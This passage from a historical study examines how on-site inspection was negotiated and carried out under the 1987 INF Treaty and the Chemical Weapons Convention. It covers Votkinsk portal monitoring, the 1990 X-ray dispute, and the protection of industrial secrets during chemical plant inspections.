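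Sometimes the Soviet government did not want an agreement at all. This best explains its position in 1946, when Stalin was willing to propose inspectors but not to give up building a bomb. It explains the test ban talks less well. A government with no interest in a deal had little reason to offer inspections and move seismic stations, or to keep negotiating after the Americans had rejected the number of inspections it proposed. Khrushchev seems to have wanted a test ban, but not enough to offer more than he already had.

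None of these motives easily explains why the change came in 1986. Gorbachev had taken power in 1985, and the new leaders judged the danger of letting inspectors in differently, although the military balance and the methods of inspection had changed little since the start of the decade.

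## 1987: Soviet acceptance and American second thoughts in the INF Treaty

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Western Europe worried most about the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. The Soviet Union most feared the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory very quickly from West Germany, where the United States began basing it in late 1983.

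To verify compliance with the treaty, each government admitted the other's inspectors to its missile bases and let a resident team watch the gates of a missile plant. This went well beyond the Stockholm inspections of 1986. It also opened American sites to Soviet inspectors, and during 1987 the United States withdrew part of its own proposal.

### From the March proposal to the December treaty

The Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive inspection at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, and in March 1987 the United States set out what it wanted. Officials said privately that about 200 Soviet inspectors would work at six to 14 American facilities that produced, assembled, stored or maintained missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* The United States would have a similar presence in the Soviet Union. Each side could also inspect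 other places where it suspected the other of making or hiding missiles, and refusing such an inspection would violate the treaty.

The Reagan administration had spent six years demanding strict inspection and accusing Moscow of breaking treaties, but it had also promised to reduce Soviet opportunities for spying. Secretary of State George Shultz said of verification that "when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter". Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, was less worried because he thought the United States would learn more from Soviet facilities than the Soviet Union would learn from American ones. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, saw some use in watching missile plants but none in searching for hidden weapons. He argued that inspectors could search many secret sites without ever being sure they had found everything, and that Soviet inspectors would be searching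 American sites too.

Gorbachev told American visitors that "you are apt to find us more demanding than you are". When Shultz raised verification with him in Moscow in April, he offered a more thorough system than the United States was prepared to accept, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which published Soviet and American records of the negotiations. By July the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to exchange data, let inspectors watch missiles being destroyed, and open its missile stocks and facilities to inspection.

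Former American officials remember Soviet negotiators as less forthcoming. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, write that the Soviets professed as much interest in verification as the Americans but offered no concrete ideas and often tried to scale back American ones. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Gorbachev could make a sweeping offer and leave his diplomats to bargain over the details. But the claim that the Soviets offered no concrete ideas is too strong. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter in Joseph Harahan's official history of the American inspection agency, credits Soviet negotiators with proposing that Americans use sensors and imaging devices at a Soviet missile plant.

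In August the United States cut its own proposal back. It dropped its demand for continuous inspection of missile production, assembly and maintenance plants, and it sought to limit sharply the right to send a team to a suspected site at short notice. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that the main reason was opposition from American intelligence agencies and European allies:

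- The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy wanted no challenge inspections in areas where Soviet inspectors might see sensitive intelligence-gathering equipment or nuclear weapon technology.
- Britain and West Germany objected to challenge inspections of suspected American missile sites near their own sensitive bases.

Officials' second reason was that Gorbachev's agreement in July to a worldwide ban made inspection less necessary. The treaty under discussion until then would have removed the missiles from Europe but let each side keep 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere. Factories and repair shops for those remaining missiles could also have supported a secret force. A worldwide ban would require these facilities to close, which would make cheating harder.

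The first reason was the same fear of espionage that Soviet governments had expressed for decades. The American agencies were worried about listening equipment and warhead designs, not about illegal missiles. Their objections probably became urgent only when Moscow started to accept inspection, because an offer that the Soviet Union was sure to reject put no American secrets at risk. The United States later made a similar retreat over challenge inspections in the chemical weapons talks.

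The second reason turned out to be partly wrong. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and would go on assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had nearly the same first stage. Bohlen and colleagues say the Americans learned this only in the final weeks of the talks. A worldwide ban would therefore not close the plant best placed to make illegal missiles. The United States again demanded a permanent team of inspectors at the gates, and the Soviet Union asked for equal access to an American plant.

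This was the last issue the negotiators settled, on 24 November. A senior American official said in the Los Angeles Times article *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987) that the Soviets had thought Washington was bluffing and would drop the demand rather than admit Soviet inspectors to American plants. That was a reasonable guess after the August retreat. The treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December, restored plant monitoring at one site in each country but not the right to inspect any suspected place.

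### The inspection rules

The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) reproduces the rules, which took the two sides through six kinds of checking:

1. In the data exchange, each side listed its missiles, launchers and related equipment, with their technical characteristics and locations. It supplied diagrams of its bases and updated the figures every six months.
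2. In baseline inspections, teams visited the listed bases and support sites, other than missile production plants, to check these figures. They had 60 days to do so, from July to the end of August 1988.
3. In elimination inspections, they watched the host burn, explode, crush or cut up its missiles.
4. In close-out inspections, they confirmed that a base had stopped all work with the banned missiles.
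5. In short-notice inspections, they returned to current or former missile sites of their choice. Each side could make 20 of these visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all.
6. For portal monitoring, up to 30 inspectors lived outside one plant in each country, for up to 13 years.

A short-notice inspection left the host little time to hide a large missile. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming, but the team did not name the site until four to 24 hours after landing. Within an hour of that, the host had to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site, and within nine hours it had to get the team there. The inspectors then had 24 hours to inspect it, or up to 32 if their escorts agreed.

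They could look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item. If the host had covered a large object, it had to show that no such item was underneath. But the rules also protected the host in several ways:

- Escorts accompanied the inspectors everywhere and examined their equipment on arrival.
- Only the host's staff could take photographs, under much the same rule as in the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions.
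- If inspectors came across a missile that the treaty did not cover, they could measure its canister and use a radiation detector, but they could not look inside.
- The host removed nuclear warheads and guidance systems before it sent missiles for destruction.
- Inspectors reported only facts and left their governments to decide whether the other side had complied.

Most of these rules are forms of managed access, but the biggest protection was the list of sites, which largely gave the intelligence agencies what they had argued for in August. Roland Lajoie, the general who ran the American inspection agency, told an audience about a year after inspections began that the treaty did not create an "anyplace, anytime" system. He said in *The INF Treaty* that his teams could visit only the 133 Soviet facilities on the list and look only for the missiles that the treaty covered. If the Soviet Union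 had hidden SS-20s in a forest or an unlisted warehouse, the Americans would have had no right to look there.

Inspectors still saw a great deal at the listed sites. Soviet officials at first said that the SS-20 became unstable outside its climate-controlled canister, so nobody could examine it. They later took one out and separated its two stages so that American inspectors could measure and weigh them with American instruments. The Soviet Union lost little by this, because it was about to destroy every SS-20 it had. This makes a ban easier to inspect than a limit, since much of what inspectors learn concerns weapons that will soon be gone.

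### Votkinsk and Magna

At Votkinsk, by contrast, inspectors had to examine a missile that the Soviet Union was keeping, the SS-25, one of its most modern weapons. The plant sent each one out by rail in a sealed canister similar in size and weight to that of the SS-20. The railcars looked alike too, and American officials said spy satellites could not tell the two missiles apart. The clearest difference was in the stages inside. The SS-25 had three stages to the SS-20's two, and its second stage was 3.07 meters long, compared with 2.87 meters for the SS-20's. The inspectors had to detect that 20-centimeter difference inside a closed canister, without learning more about the SS-25 than the Soviet Union would tolerate.

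The American inspectors could patrol the plant's fence but never go in. All large shipments had to leave through a single gate, and Soviet officials had to declare in advance any large enough to hold a banned missile. The inspectors stopped each missile railcar, measured it, then went inside and measured the canister. Infrared equipment recorded the outline of passing vehicles and compared it with that of an SS-20. Eight times a year, the inspectors could choose a missile and have the Soviets open the end of its canister. The third stage still blocked most of their view of the second, so in 1989 the United States was negotiating for an instrument that could reach into the canister and measure the second stage.

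Opening eight canisters a year was more likely to expose large-scale cheating than a single illegal missile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 missiles left the plant in a year, ten of them SS-20s in SS-25 canisters. If inspectors chose eight at random, they would have a 67 percent chance of opening at least one containing an SS-20. If there were only one SS-20 among the 80, their chance of finding it would be 10 percent.

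The United States wanted to close this gap with CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that could image every missile railcar. It would show whether there was, in Lajoie's words, "a missile inside of a missile", meaning an SS-20 in a sleeve that made it look like an SS-25. Lajoie admitted that this was not the most likely way to cheat at the one Soviet plant where 30 Americans lived outside the gate. But Harahan records that the US government did not consider the monitoring complete until the machine was working.

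The X-ray machine caused the most serious dispute of the inspections. In December 1989 the two governments agreed on which equipment the inspectors could use. Two months later, Soviet officials at Votkinsk raised objections about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of magnetic tapes. Harahan's account does not give their reason for the last objection. They may have worried that analysts in Washington could study a tape of the SS-25's interior for years, whereas inspectors would forget most of what they glimpsed through an open canister.

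On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans X-ray it. It stood in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, for more than a week. On the evening of 9 March, Soviet officials said they were moving it out and that other railcars would follow without being X-rayed. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, said they had denied his government its rights under the treaty. At his request, they opened the canister. Two more missiles then left after inspection by hand, but without an X-ray.

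Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk, who spent five days reviewing how the machine worked and agreed on changes to meet the Soviet concerns. According to Harahan, CargoScan could still do everything the two sides had agreed it could do. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning the railcars. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in the treaty's implementation.

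The Soviet response suggests that officials were protecting the SS-25, not smuggling out SS-20s. They opened the first canister when Peterson asked, and they accepted the scans once the procedures had changed. The evidence is weaker for the two later railcars, which left without either check. The settlement also depended on both governments wanting one. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, concludes from this treaty and two others that success in resolving such disputes often depends more on politics than on technique. The treaty's Special Verification Commission gave the two sides a place to work in private. It met 26 times in 13 years, wrote the detailed inspection procedures and later amended them 16 times.

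The American counterpart to Votkinsk was Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, near Salt Lake City, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. It posed no similar verification problem, because the United States made no permitted missile there that could pass for a banned one. Bohlen and colleagues say the Soviets insisted on "optical equality", so they got a plant to monitor because the Americans had one.

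The rest of the Magna complex still made other rocket motors, and the Americans put a double fence around the part where work on the Pershing had been done. Soviet inspectors patrolled the fence and watched the 400 to 500 vehicles that came and went each week. They had a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether any large cargo was larger than a Pershing II first stage. They later installed scales but no X-ray machine. The United States thus met the demand for equal treatment at a site where the inspectors had little to see.

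### What the inspections achieved and exposed

The two countries finished destroying their declared missiles in May 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, for a total of 2,692. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counts the inspections up to June 1994:

| Type of inspection | By the United States | By the Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
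| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| Portal monitoring | 290 | 279 |
| Total | 749 | 554 |

The United States made more baseline and close-out inspections because the Soviet Union had more sites. Each side made 105 short-notice inspections, exactly the number the quotas allowed for the first six years. Both governments evidently thought these visits worth making even after the missiles were gone. The Americans were especially interested in former SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for the SS-25. An SS-25 carried one warhead and an SS-20 carried three, so inspectors could compare the radiation to help tell which missile was in a canister. Richter writes that the baseline inspections generally confirmed the data the two sides had exchanged.

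In their own accounts, the inspectors say little about lost secrets. Richter reports that each side's teams learned a significant amount about the other's forces, operations and doctrines, but he presents this as a source of trust. Lajoie was struck by how routine the access had become. In August 1988 his inspectors climbed into a missile canister at the Kapustin Yar missile test site to get out of the rain. Four years earlier, as a military attaché in Moscow, he would have been in serious trouble for going within 100 miles of the site.

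These accounts do not show that inspection was harmless. Lajoie ran the American agency and Harahan wrote its official history, so neither was likely to dwell on damage, and either government would probably have classified a serious loss. Still, both governments included similar inspections in the 1991 START treaty on long-range missiles, which they would have been less likely to do if the first three years had exposed something vital.

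Inspection rights under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, although the ban had no end date. From 2014 the US government reported that Russia had violated the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Inspections had stopped before the violation, so it does not show that they failed. But even under the original rules, inspectors could have visited only the sites on the old list, and a new missile could have been somewhere else.

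### Whether inspectors added much to satellites

Some American specialists thought at the time that the inspections were mostly symbolic. In *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, written as the Senate prepared to debate the treaty, Thomas Halsted, a former official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that politicians had oversold them. He expected satellites and electronic eavesdropping to matter more than inspections, because they would supply the grounds for any challenge. If inspectors then found nothing, Washington might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence. He thought inspections would reassure Americans most when they already believed that the Soviets were complying.

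Halsted also saw almost no motive for the Soviet Union to cheat. It could hit any SS-20 target with an SS-25, which it was free to build openly. An illegal SS-20 would risk exposure and bring hardly any military benefit.

Lajoie accepted part of this argument. He called national technical means "by far the more crucial capability", because satellites could cover the whole Soviet Union while his teams could go only to listed sites. In an earlier study for the Pentagon, *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, Baker, Hart and Doherty had similarly concluded that inspection could supplement satellites but not replace them. They also warned that the access needed to make inspection most useful might be too intrusive for the United States and its allies, and the events of August 1987 confirmed this.

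But satellites could not see inside the canisters at Votkinsk, so without inspectors the United States would have had to trust that every missile leaving the plant was an SS-25. At SS-25 bases, the two governments agreed on a way to count missiles by satellite instead of sending inspectors. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the missile shelters at one base and leave the missiles in view. The Soviet Union had six hours to comply and had to keep the roofs open until 12 hours after the request.

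Halsted's point about motive is harder to answer. It gave good reason to expect little cheating, but only while the Soviet Union could build as many SS-25s as it liked. The two governments were already negotiating limits on long-range missiles, and under such limits a hidden force of SS-20s, with three warheads each, would have been more useful. Inspection could also help win Senate votes, a political use that Halsted recognized but disliked. The treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and Reagan had spent years telling Americans that agreements without inspectors were worthless.

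### Why the Soviet Union accepted

The Pershing II gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to want the treaty. American officials put its range at no more than 1,800 kilometers, just too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but the Soviets believed it could hit the capital and destroy the leadership with almost no warning. The National Security Archive says the Soviet military supported the treaty for this reason, though many officers opposed also giving up the shorter-range missiles. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal that is worth more to the inspected state can survive more exposure. Bohlen and colleagues argue that once the Soviets had secured the removal of the American missiles, they recognized they could not have the treaty without accepting the main American demands on verification.

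The missiles do not explain the timing, however. When the first Pershings arrived in 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. It returned in early 1985, shortly before Gorbachev took power, but made its large concessions only under him. He wanted calmer relations with the West so that he could reform the Soviet economy, and he hoped to follow the INF Treaty with a 50 percent cut in long-range weapons before Reagan left office. These aims gave him more reason than his predecessors to want a missile treaty. He also valued secrecy less than they had, because he thought that much of the old Soviet diplomacy had been "toughness for toughness' sake".

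Trust between the two sides grew more clearly after the inspections began than before they were agreed. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, saw the new Soviet position on verification as a symbol of growing trust, but there is little sign that trust came first. Gorbachev complained to the Politburo in April that Shultz was interested only in extracting concessions, and in October he accused the Americans of trying to squeeze as much as possible out of him. On 10 September, Reagan's advisers met Reagan in a Miami hotel room and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

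In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival can make an intrusive agreement possible. In her account, a government sure that its rival will cheat sees no point in a deal, while one sure that its rival will comply sees no need to accept the burdens of inspection. Political upheaval in the rival country can make a government that expected cheating less certain. A deal then becomes worth the risk, but only with enough monitoring to detect cheating. She calls this pathway "risking".

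To use invented numbers, suppose a deal is worth 4 to a government if its rival complies and −10 if the rival cheats undetected. Intrusive inspection does 1 unit of harm because of what it exposes, but it catches cheating early enough to reduce the loss from cheating to 1.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Deal without inspection | Deal with intrusive inspection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
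| 90 percent | −8.6 | −1.5 | No deal |
| 50 percent | −3.0 | 0.5 | Deal with inspection |
| 10 percent | 2.6 | 2.5 | Deal without inspection |

The American side of the INF story fits this argument well. Reagan's government had been confident that the Soviet Union would cheat. Gorbachev made the government less certain of that, but not confident that he was honest, and it asked for the most intrusive inspections it had ever sought in a nuclear treaty. The argument also explains the August retreat, since governments weigh the harm from exposure too, and American agencies had just raised their estimate of that harm.

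It explains the Soviet side less well. Vaynman points to memos from late 1986 in which Gorbachev's advisers discussed Reagan's falling popularity, his party's losses in the midterm elections and the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales. She infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether the United States had become serious about arms control, but she acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce. A February 1987 memo by Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev suggests a different reading of the same news. Yakovlev argued that Reagan was now weak and surrounded by hard-liners, so Moscow would have to make a major new offer to get any agreement before he left office. His argument concerned the time left to reach a deal rather than whether the Americans would cheat.

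Upheaval had also failed to produce a deal a few years earlier. The Soviet Union changed leaders three times between November 1982 and March 1985, which should have made Washington less certain about Soviet intentions, but for most of that time the two sides were deadlocked or not negotiating about these missiles. One such period does not refute Vaynman, who claims only that upheaval makes agreements more likely, but it does suggest that uncertainty was not enough without a Soviet leader who wanted the treaty and was willing to let American inspectors measure his missiles to get it.

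## 1980 to 1993: how the chemical industry's secrets shaped the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched one missile plant in each country from outside its gate. Verifying a ban on chemical weapons required sending inspectors inside civilian factories, which in the West mostly belonged to private firms. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans states from developing, making, holding or using such weapons. Its negotiators had to find a way to inspect chemical plants without revealing firms' recipes to their competitors.

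The ban extends to civilian plants because poison gases and ordinary products share ingredients and equipment. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper from a research agency of the US Congress, nearly all the chemicals used to make poison gases are also used to make products such as pesticides, medicines, plastics and paints. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be turned in one step into mustard agent, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. The equipment needed is widely sold, and satellite images cannot show what is in a reactor. The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants, with roughly a third of the world's capacity.

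About 40 states took a direct part in the talks at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. According to Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), the talks gathered pace in 1980, when the conference set up a special committee, and again in 1984, when delegates agreed on the structure of a draft that they could keep revising. Some states, particularly the United States and Britain, had already ruled out a treaty as simple as the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors. One reason they gave was that chemical weapons had more military value, so a secret stockpile would matter more.

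### What a visiting chemist could learn

Most makers of bulk chemicals use methods that anyone can look up. A firm's advantage often lies in small improvements that raise yield, cut costs or make the product purer. Firms leave much of this knowledge unpatented, because patents publish the ideas and some foreign courts will not enforce them. But trade secret law does not protect a firm from a rival that works out the same method independently, and theft is hard to prove. Rohm and Haas, a chemical company in Philadelphia, spent more than five years tracing a stolen formula for latex paint to an Australian competitor.

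The Office of Technology Assessment describes several ways in which an inspection could expose such confidential business information:

- Container labels and shipping papers could identify the raw materials, their purity and the suppliers.
- Instrument panels could show the exact temperature and pressure of a reaction.
- Piping diagrams, together with a walk through the plant, could let an engineer work out how materials flow through the process.
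- Production records could reveal yields, capacity and customers.
- Residue from a valve or seal could show what else the firm had made with the same equipment.

A sample reveals more than a visual inspection because inspectors can study it later. An engineer who walks past a reactor has to notice the right gauge and remember the reading. A laboratory can test a few grams of material for solvents, by-products and traces of a catalyst, and test it again when someone thinks of a new question. It is also harder for the owner to remove one ingredient from a mixture than to tape over a gauge.

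Written reports worried companies too. A study commissioned by the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the leading American trade group, found that a trained engineer could combine individually harmless figures to reconstruct a company's methods. Many firms already obtained their competitors' environmental reports by having law firms or consultants request them. Industry therefore wanted to declare its production in broad ranges instead of exact figures.

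American chemical companies were used to government inspectors, but those inspectors were bound by American law. The convention's inspectors would work for an international organization and come from many countries, including economic competitors. Firms that specialized in a single reaction or a narrow market had the most to lose from a leak, because one process could account for most of their value.

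### The demand for challenge inspections

Inspecting declared plants would not catch a government that made nerve gas elsewhere. In February 1984, the United Kingdom's *Verification and Compliance* argued that the treaty also needed challenge inspections for suspected violations that routine visits might miss. Two months later, Vice President George Bush took an American draft treaty to Geneva. It proposed challenge inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless* that this proposal shocked other governments. Bush argued that no sensible government would sign a treaty without a way to check whether it was getting what it had agreed to.

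The Soviet Union objected that the American draft was unequal. The draft's challenge inspections applied only to facilities that a government owned or controlled, which meant every factory in the Soviet Union but few chemical plants in the United States. In 1986 the Americans extended the proposal to private plants. In August 1987, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the conference that his government would accept challenge inspections without a right of refusal.

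This fitted the wider change in Soviet policy that had already led to the Stockholm agreement and would soon lead to the INF Treaty. It also made the United States responsible for its own proposal. In the same month, American intelligence agencies were getting challenge inspections cut from the American position on missiles. Soviet negotiators probably saw some advantage in accepting an offer that the United States was beginning to regret, though they would have had to admit inspectors if the Americans had kept to it.

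American doubts about the chemical proposal became official policy in 1991. According to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, the United States introduced a new text on challenge inspections on 15 July, with Britain, Japan and Australia as co-sponsors. The new text gave up the unlimited access of the 1984 draft. That November, Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, wrote that the US administration increasingly tended to favor a limited right of refusal. He attributed this mainly to fear that leaks would harm national security. The GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, listed challenge inspections among the issues still holding up the treaty.

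American negotiators often talked about trade secrets, such as a recipe that a chemical company might lose to a competitor, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that protecting military and intelligence sites was a much greater problem in the talks. A challenge inspection could take foreigners into a laboratory, weapons store or listening post that had nothing to do with chemicals. The US Constitution's protection of private property from unreasonable searches posed another difficulty. If the owner of a suspected plant refused entry, officials would probably need a criminal search warrant, and to get one they might have to reveal the intelligence behind the accusation.

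Britain had supported challenge inspections from the start, and it chose to test what they would expose rather than abandon them. In June 1989, a minister told Parliament that British officials were carrying out trial inspections at military sites (Hansard, 1989). The purpose was to see whether Britain could prove its compliance while protecting its security interests (Hansard, 1990). Negotiators found it harder to agree on how far a challenge inspection could go than to accept the idea of having one. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote that this was partly because they had originally imagined such inspections as dramatic measures of last resort.

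Western governments were no more open about conventional weapons. In the talks that led to the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, France and Britain rejected inspection of arms factories. According to Greco, they complained that inspectors would have access to their plants but not to those in North America or in the Soviet Union east of the Urals. The treaty also let a state refuse a challenge inspection if it gave reasonable assurance that the area contained no weapons or equipment limited by the treaty.

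Some developing countries also wanted less inspection. They cited national security, and some feared that routine visits would hold back their young chemical industries. In June 1992, twelve of them, including China, India and Iran, filed joint papers on the articles covering civilian industry and challenge inspections, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992). In July, fourteen proposed joint amendments to the chairman's draft. By then, governments on all sides were trying to limit access to some of their own sites.

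### How industry joined the drafting

The American chemical industry, part of which had made poison gas in World War I, lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. During the Vietnam War, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange persuaded the large chemical companies that military work could ruin their reputations.

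The Chemical Manufacturers Association began supporting a ban in 1978. Its 180 members owned more than 90 percent of American chemical production capacity, and they no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no military sales to lose. Opposing the treaty would have looked bad. They also expected better inspection rules if they helped write them than if they left the work to diplomats. In October 1987, two months after the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections, the association's board formally committed the industry to work for the treaty. Senior executives from ten large companies met regularly with American officials.

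Other countries' trade associations joined this effort. In September 1989, about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra at a conference of governments and industry. The companies there represented about 95 percent of world chemical production. Associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia pledged to work with governments for a global ban. Greco notes that many also offered to monitor and regulate themselves. After Canberra, an industry forum met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva.

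At one of these meetings, in June 1991, diplomats and industry representatives spent three days on practical questions such as the lists of controlled chemicals, the handling of company data and the analysis of industrial samples, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991). Will Carpenter, who chaired the CMA's working group, later said that industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what the treaty needed. He had an interest in claiming credit, but the Office of Technology Assessment also concludes that industry experts shaped the inspection procedures and several of the rules that protect company information.

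In June 1991, the Chemical Manufacturers Association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections at every plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. The existing plan concentrated on plants, mostly in the West, that made particular dual-use chemicals. Spreading inspections more widely would make a visit to any one plant less likely, subject foreign competitors to the same burden, and make it riskier for a government to make weapons in an ordinary factory.

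The US government first favored this proposal, then worked to narrow it because some highly sensitive American military facilities made or stored controlled chemicals, and officials did not want routine international inspections there. On this point, the companies were more willing to accept inspectors, despite their commercial secrets, than the officials protecting military secrets. Some developing countries also wanted narrower coverage. The negotiators extended the inspections well beyond the original plan, but not as far as the companies had asked.

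Companies also hoped the treaty would increase their sales. American exporters needed licenses to sell many chemicals abroad, and they complained that foreign rivals faced fewer restrictions. They could use the treaty to argue for easier trade with countries that joined it and complied. Companies still made their support conditional on careful inspection rules, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned of a political backlash if they found the rules too burdensome.

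### Trial inspections

Before agreeing on rules, governments held trial inspections at their own plants and military sites. EER Systems Corporation, a contractor for the US arms control agency, analyzed more than 40 of these trials. Some were joint exercises between two countries. Britain and Germany reported on two in February 1991, and Poland and the Soviet Union reported on one that August.

In a trial at a civilian plant, reported in the Conference on Disarmament's documents for 1989, government experts played the role of an international authority. The organizers wanted to know whether inspectors could establish with enough certainty that a plant was doing only permitted work, and whether they could check quantities and visit the production area while protecting company data.

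The third American trial, at a Monsanto agricultural chemicals plant in Luling, Louisiana, directly tested the risk of industrial espionage. The United States filed its report on the trial in Geneva in August 1991. The organizers put a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant on the inspection team and told him to gather as much proprietary information as he could. By looking around and auditing the plant's records, he learned enough to save a competitor significant development time and money.

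The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, because the engineer had two and a half days to concentrate on spying, did none of an inspector's normal work and was supervised less closely than his colleagues. But an industrial security expert told the agency that a real spy would have the advantage of arriving with extensive knowledge of the plant and a list of specific questions. The trial showed that inspectors could steal valuable information if nobody controlled what they saw, but it did not show how much they would learn under the treaty's rules.

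An earlier American trial had tested a way to control documents. According to the report the United States filed in June 1990, the company installed a locked container at the plant for sensitive papers and drawings that inspectors would need on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential facility drawings, piping diagrams or descriptions of operating procedures. They could therefore consult the documents again without keeping a second set of the company's secrets at their headquarters.

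Chemical companies already faced espionage without international inspections. In a 1992 survey of American firms, eight of the 11 chemical companies that replied reported attempts to take their proprietary information. They put the cost of six of these incidents at $86.25 million. Current or former employees were involved in 37 percent of the incidents in the chemical industry. The sample was tiny, and companies that had suffered thefts may have been more likely to reply. Still, the Office of Technology Assessment reasonably concluded that bribing an employee would usually be easier than placing a spy on an international inspection team and getting it sent to the right plant. The office expected the treaty to increase the industry's exposure to espionage only marginally.

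### The treaty's protections

The treaty protects companies first by inspecting most lightly the chemicals with the most commercial use. It lists chemicals in three schedules and adds a fourth category for other organic chemicals:

| Category | Commercial use | Must report above, per year | Routine inspection above, per year | Notice | Longest routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and their last-stage ingredients | Little or none | 100 grams | 10 kilograms | 24 hours | Set for each site |
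| Schedule 2: other key ingredients and potential agents | Low to moderate | 1 kilogram to 1 metric ton | 10 kilograms to 10 metric tons | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: older agents and other ingredients | High | 30 metric tons | 200 metric tons | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | High | 200 metric tons, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 metric tons | 120 hours | 24 hours |

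No site in the last three categories has to accept more than two routine inspections a year. For a Schedule 2 plant, the host state and the international organization normally negotiate a facility agreement that specifies which areas inspectors can enter, which records they can read and where they can ask for samples. Inspectors have automatic access to those areas. If something remains unclear, they can ask to see other parts of the site, but the host has to agree.

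Inspectors can interview staff with government representatives present, but they can ask only for information they need for the inspection. The host can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader still thinks the question matters, the team can submit it in writing and record any refusal in its report. The host's staff take any photographs, as they did under the INF Treaty.

The rules on samples address the fear that laboratory analysis would reveal too much. The host's staff normally collect the sample while inspectors watch, and the host can keep a portion or a duplicate. The sample is analyzed on site where possible. A company can also ask that the test show only whether the sample contains chemicals controlled by the treaty, rather than everything in it. If inspectors have to send a sample away, it goes to laboratories that the organization has approved.

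Managed access provides stronger protection during challenge inspections. The host cannot refuse the inspection, but it negotiates with the team over what the team will see. The treaty's Verification Annex lets it:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment
- log off computers and turn off instruments that display data
- limit sample analysis to listed chemicals and the substances they break down into
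- ask inspectors to choose some of the buildings or rooms at random instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

Random selection keeps most of a site private, but any room could be inspected. If a host has 40 similar rooms and lets inspectors choose ten, 30 stay closed, but a single room with illegal material still has a one-in-four chance of being inspected. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

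The same rules slow a challenge inspection. The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. It can then dispute the boundary of the area to be inspected, and it has up to 108 hours from the team's arrival to let inspectors inside. Vehicles leaving the site are subject to monitoring in the meantime. The inspection can last up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. A three-quarters majority of the organization's Executive Council can also stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours.

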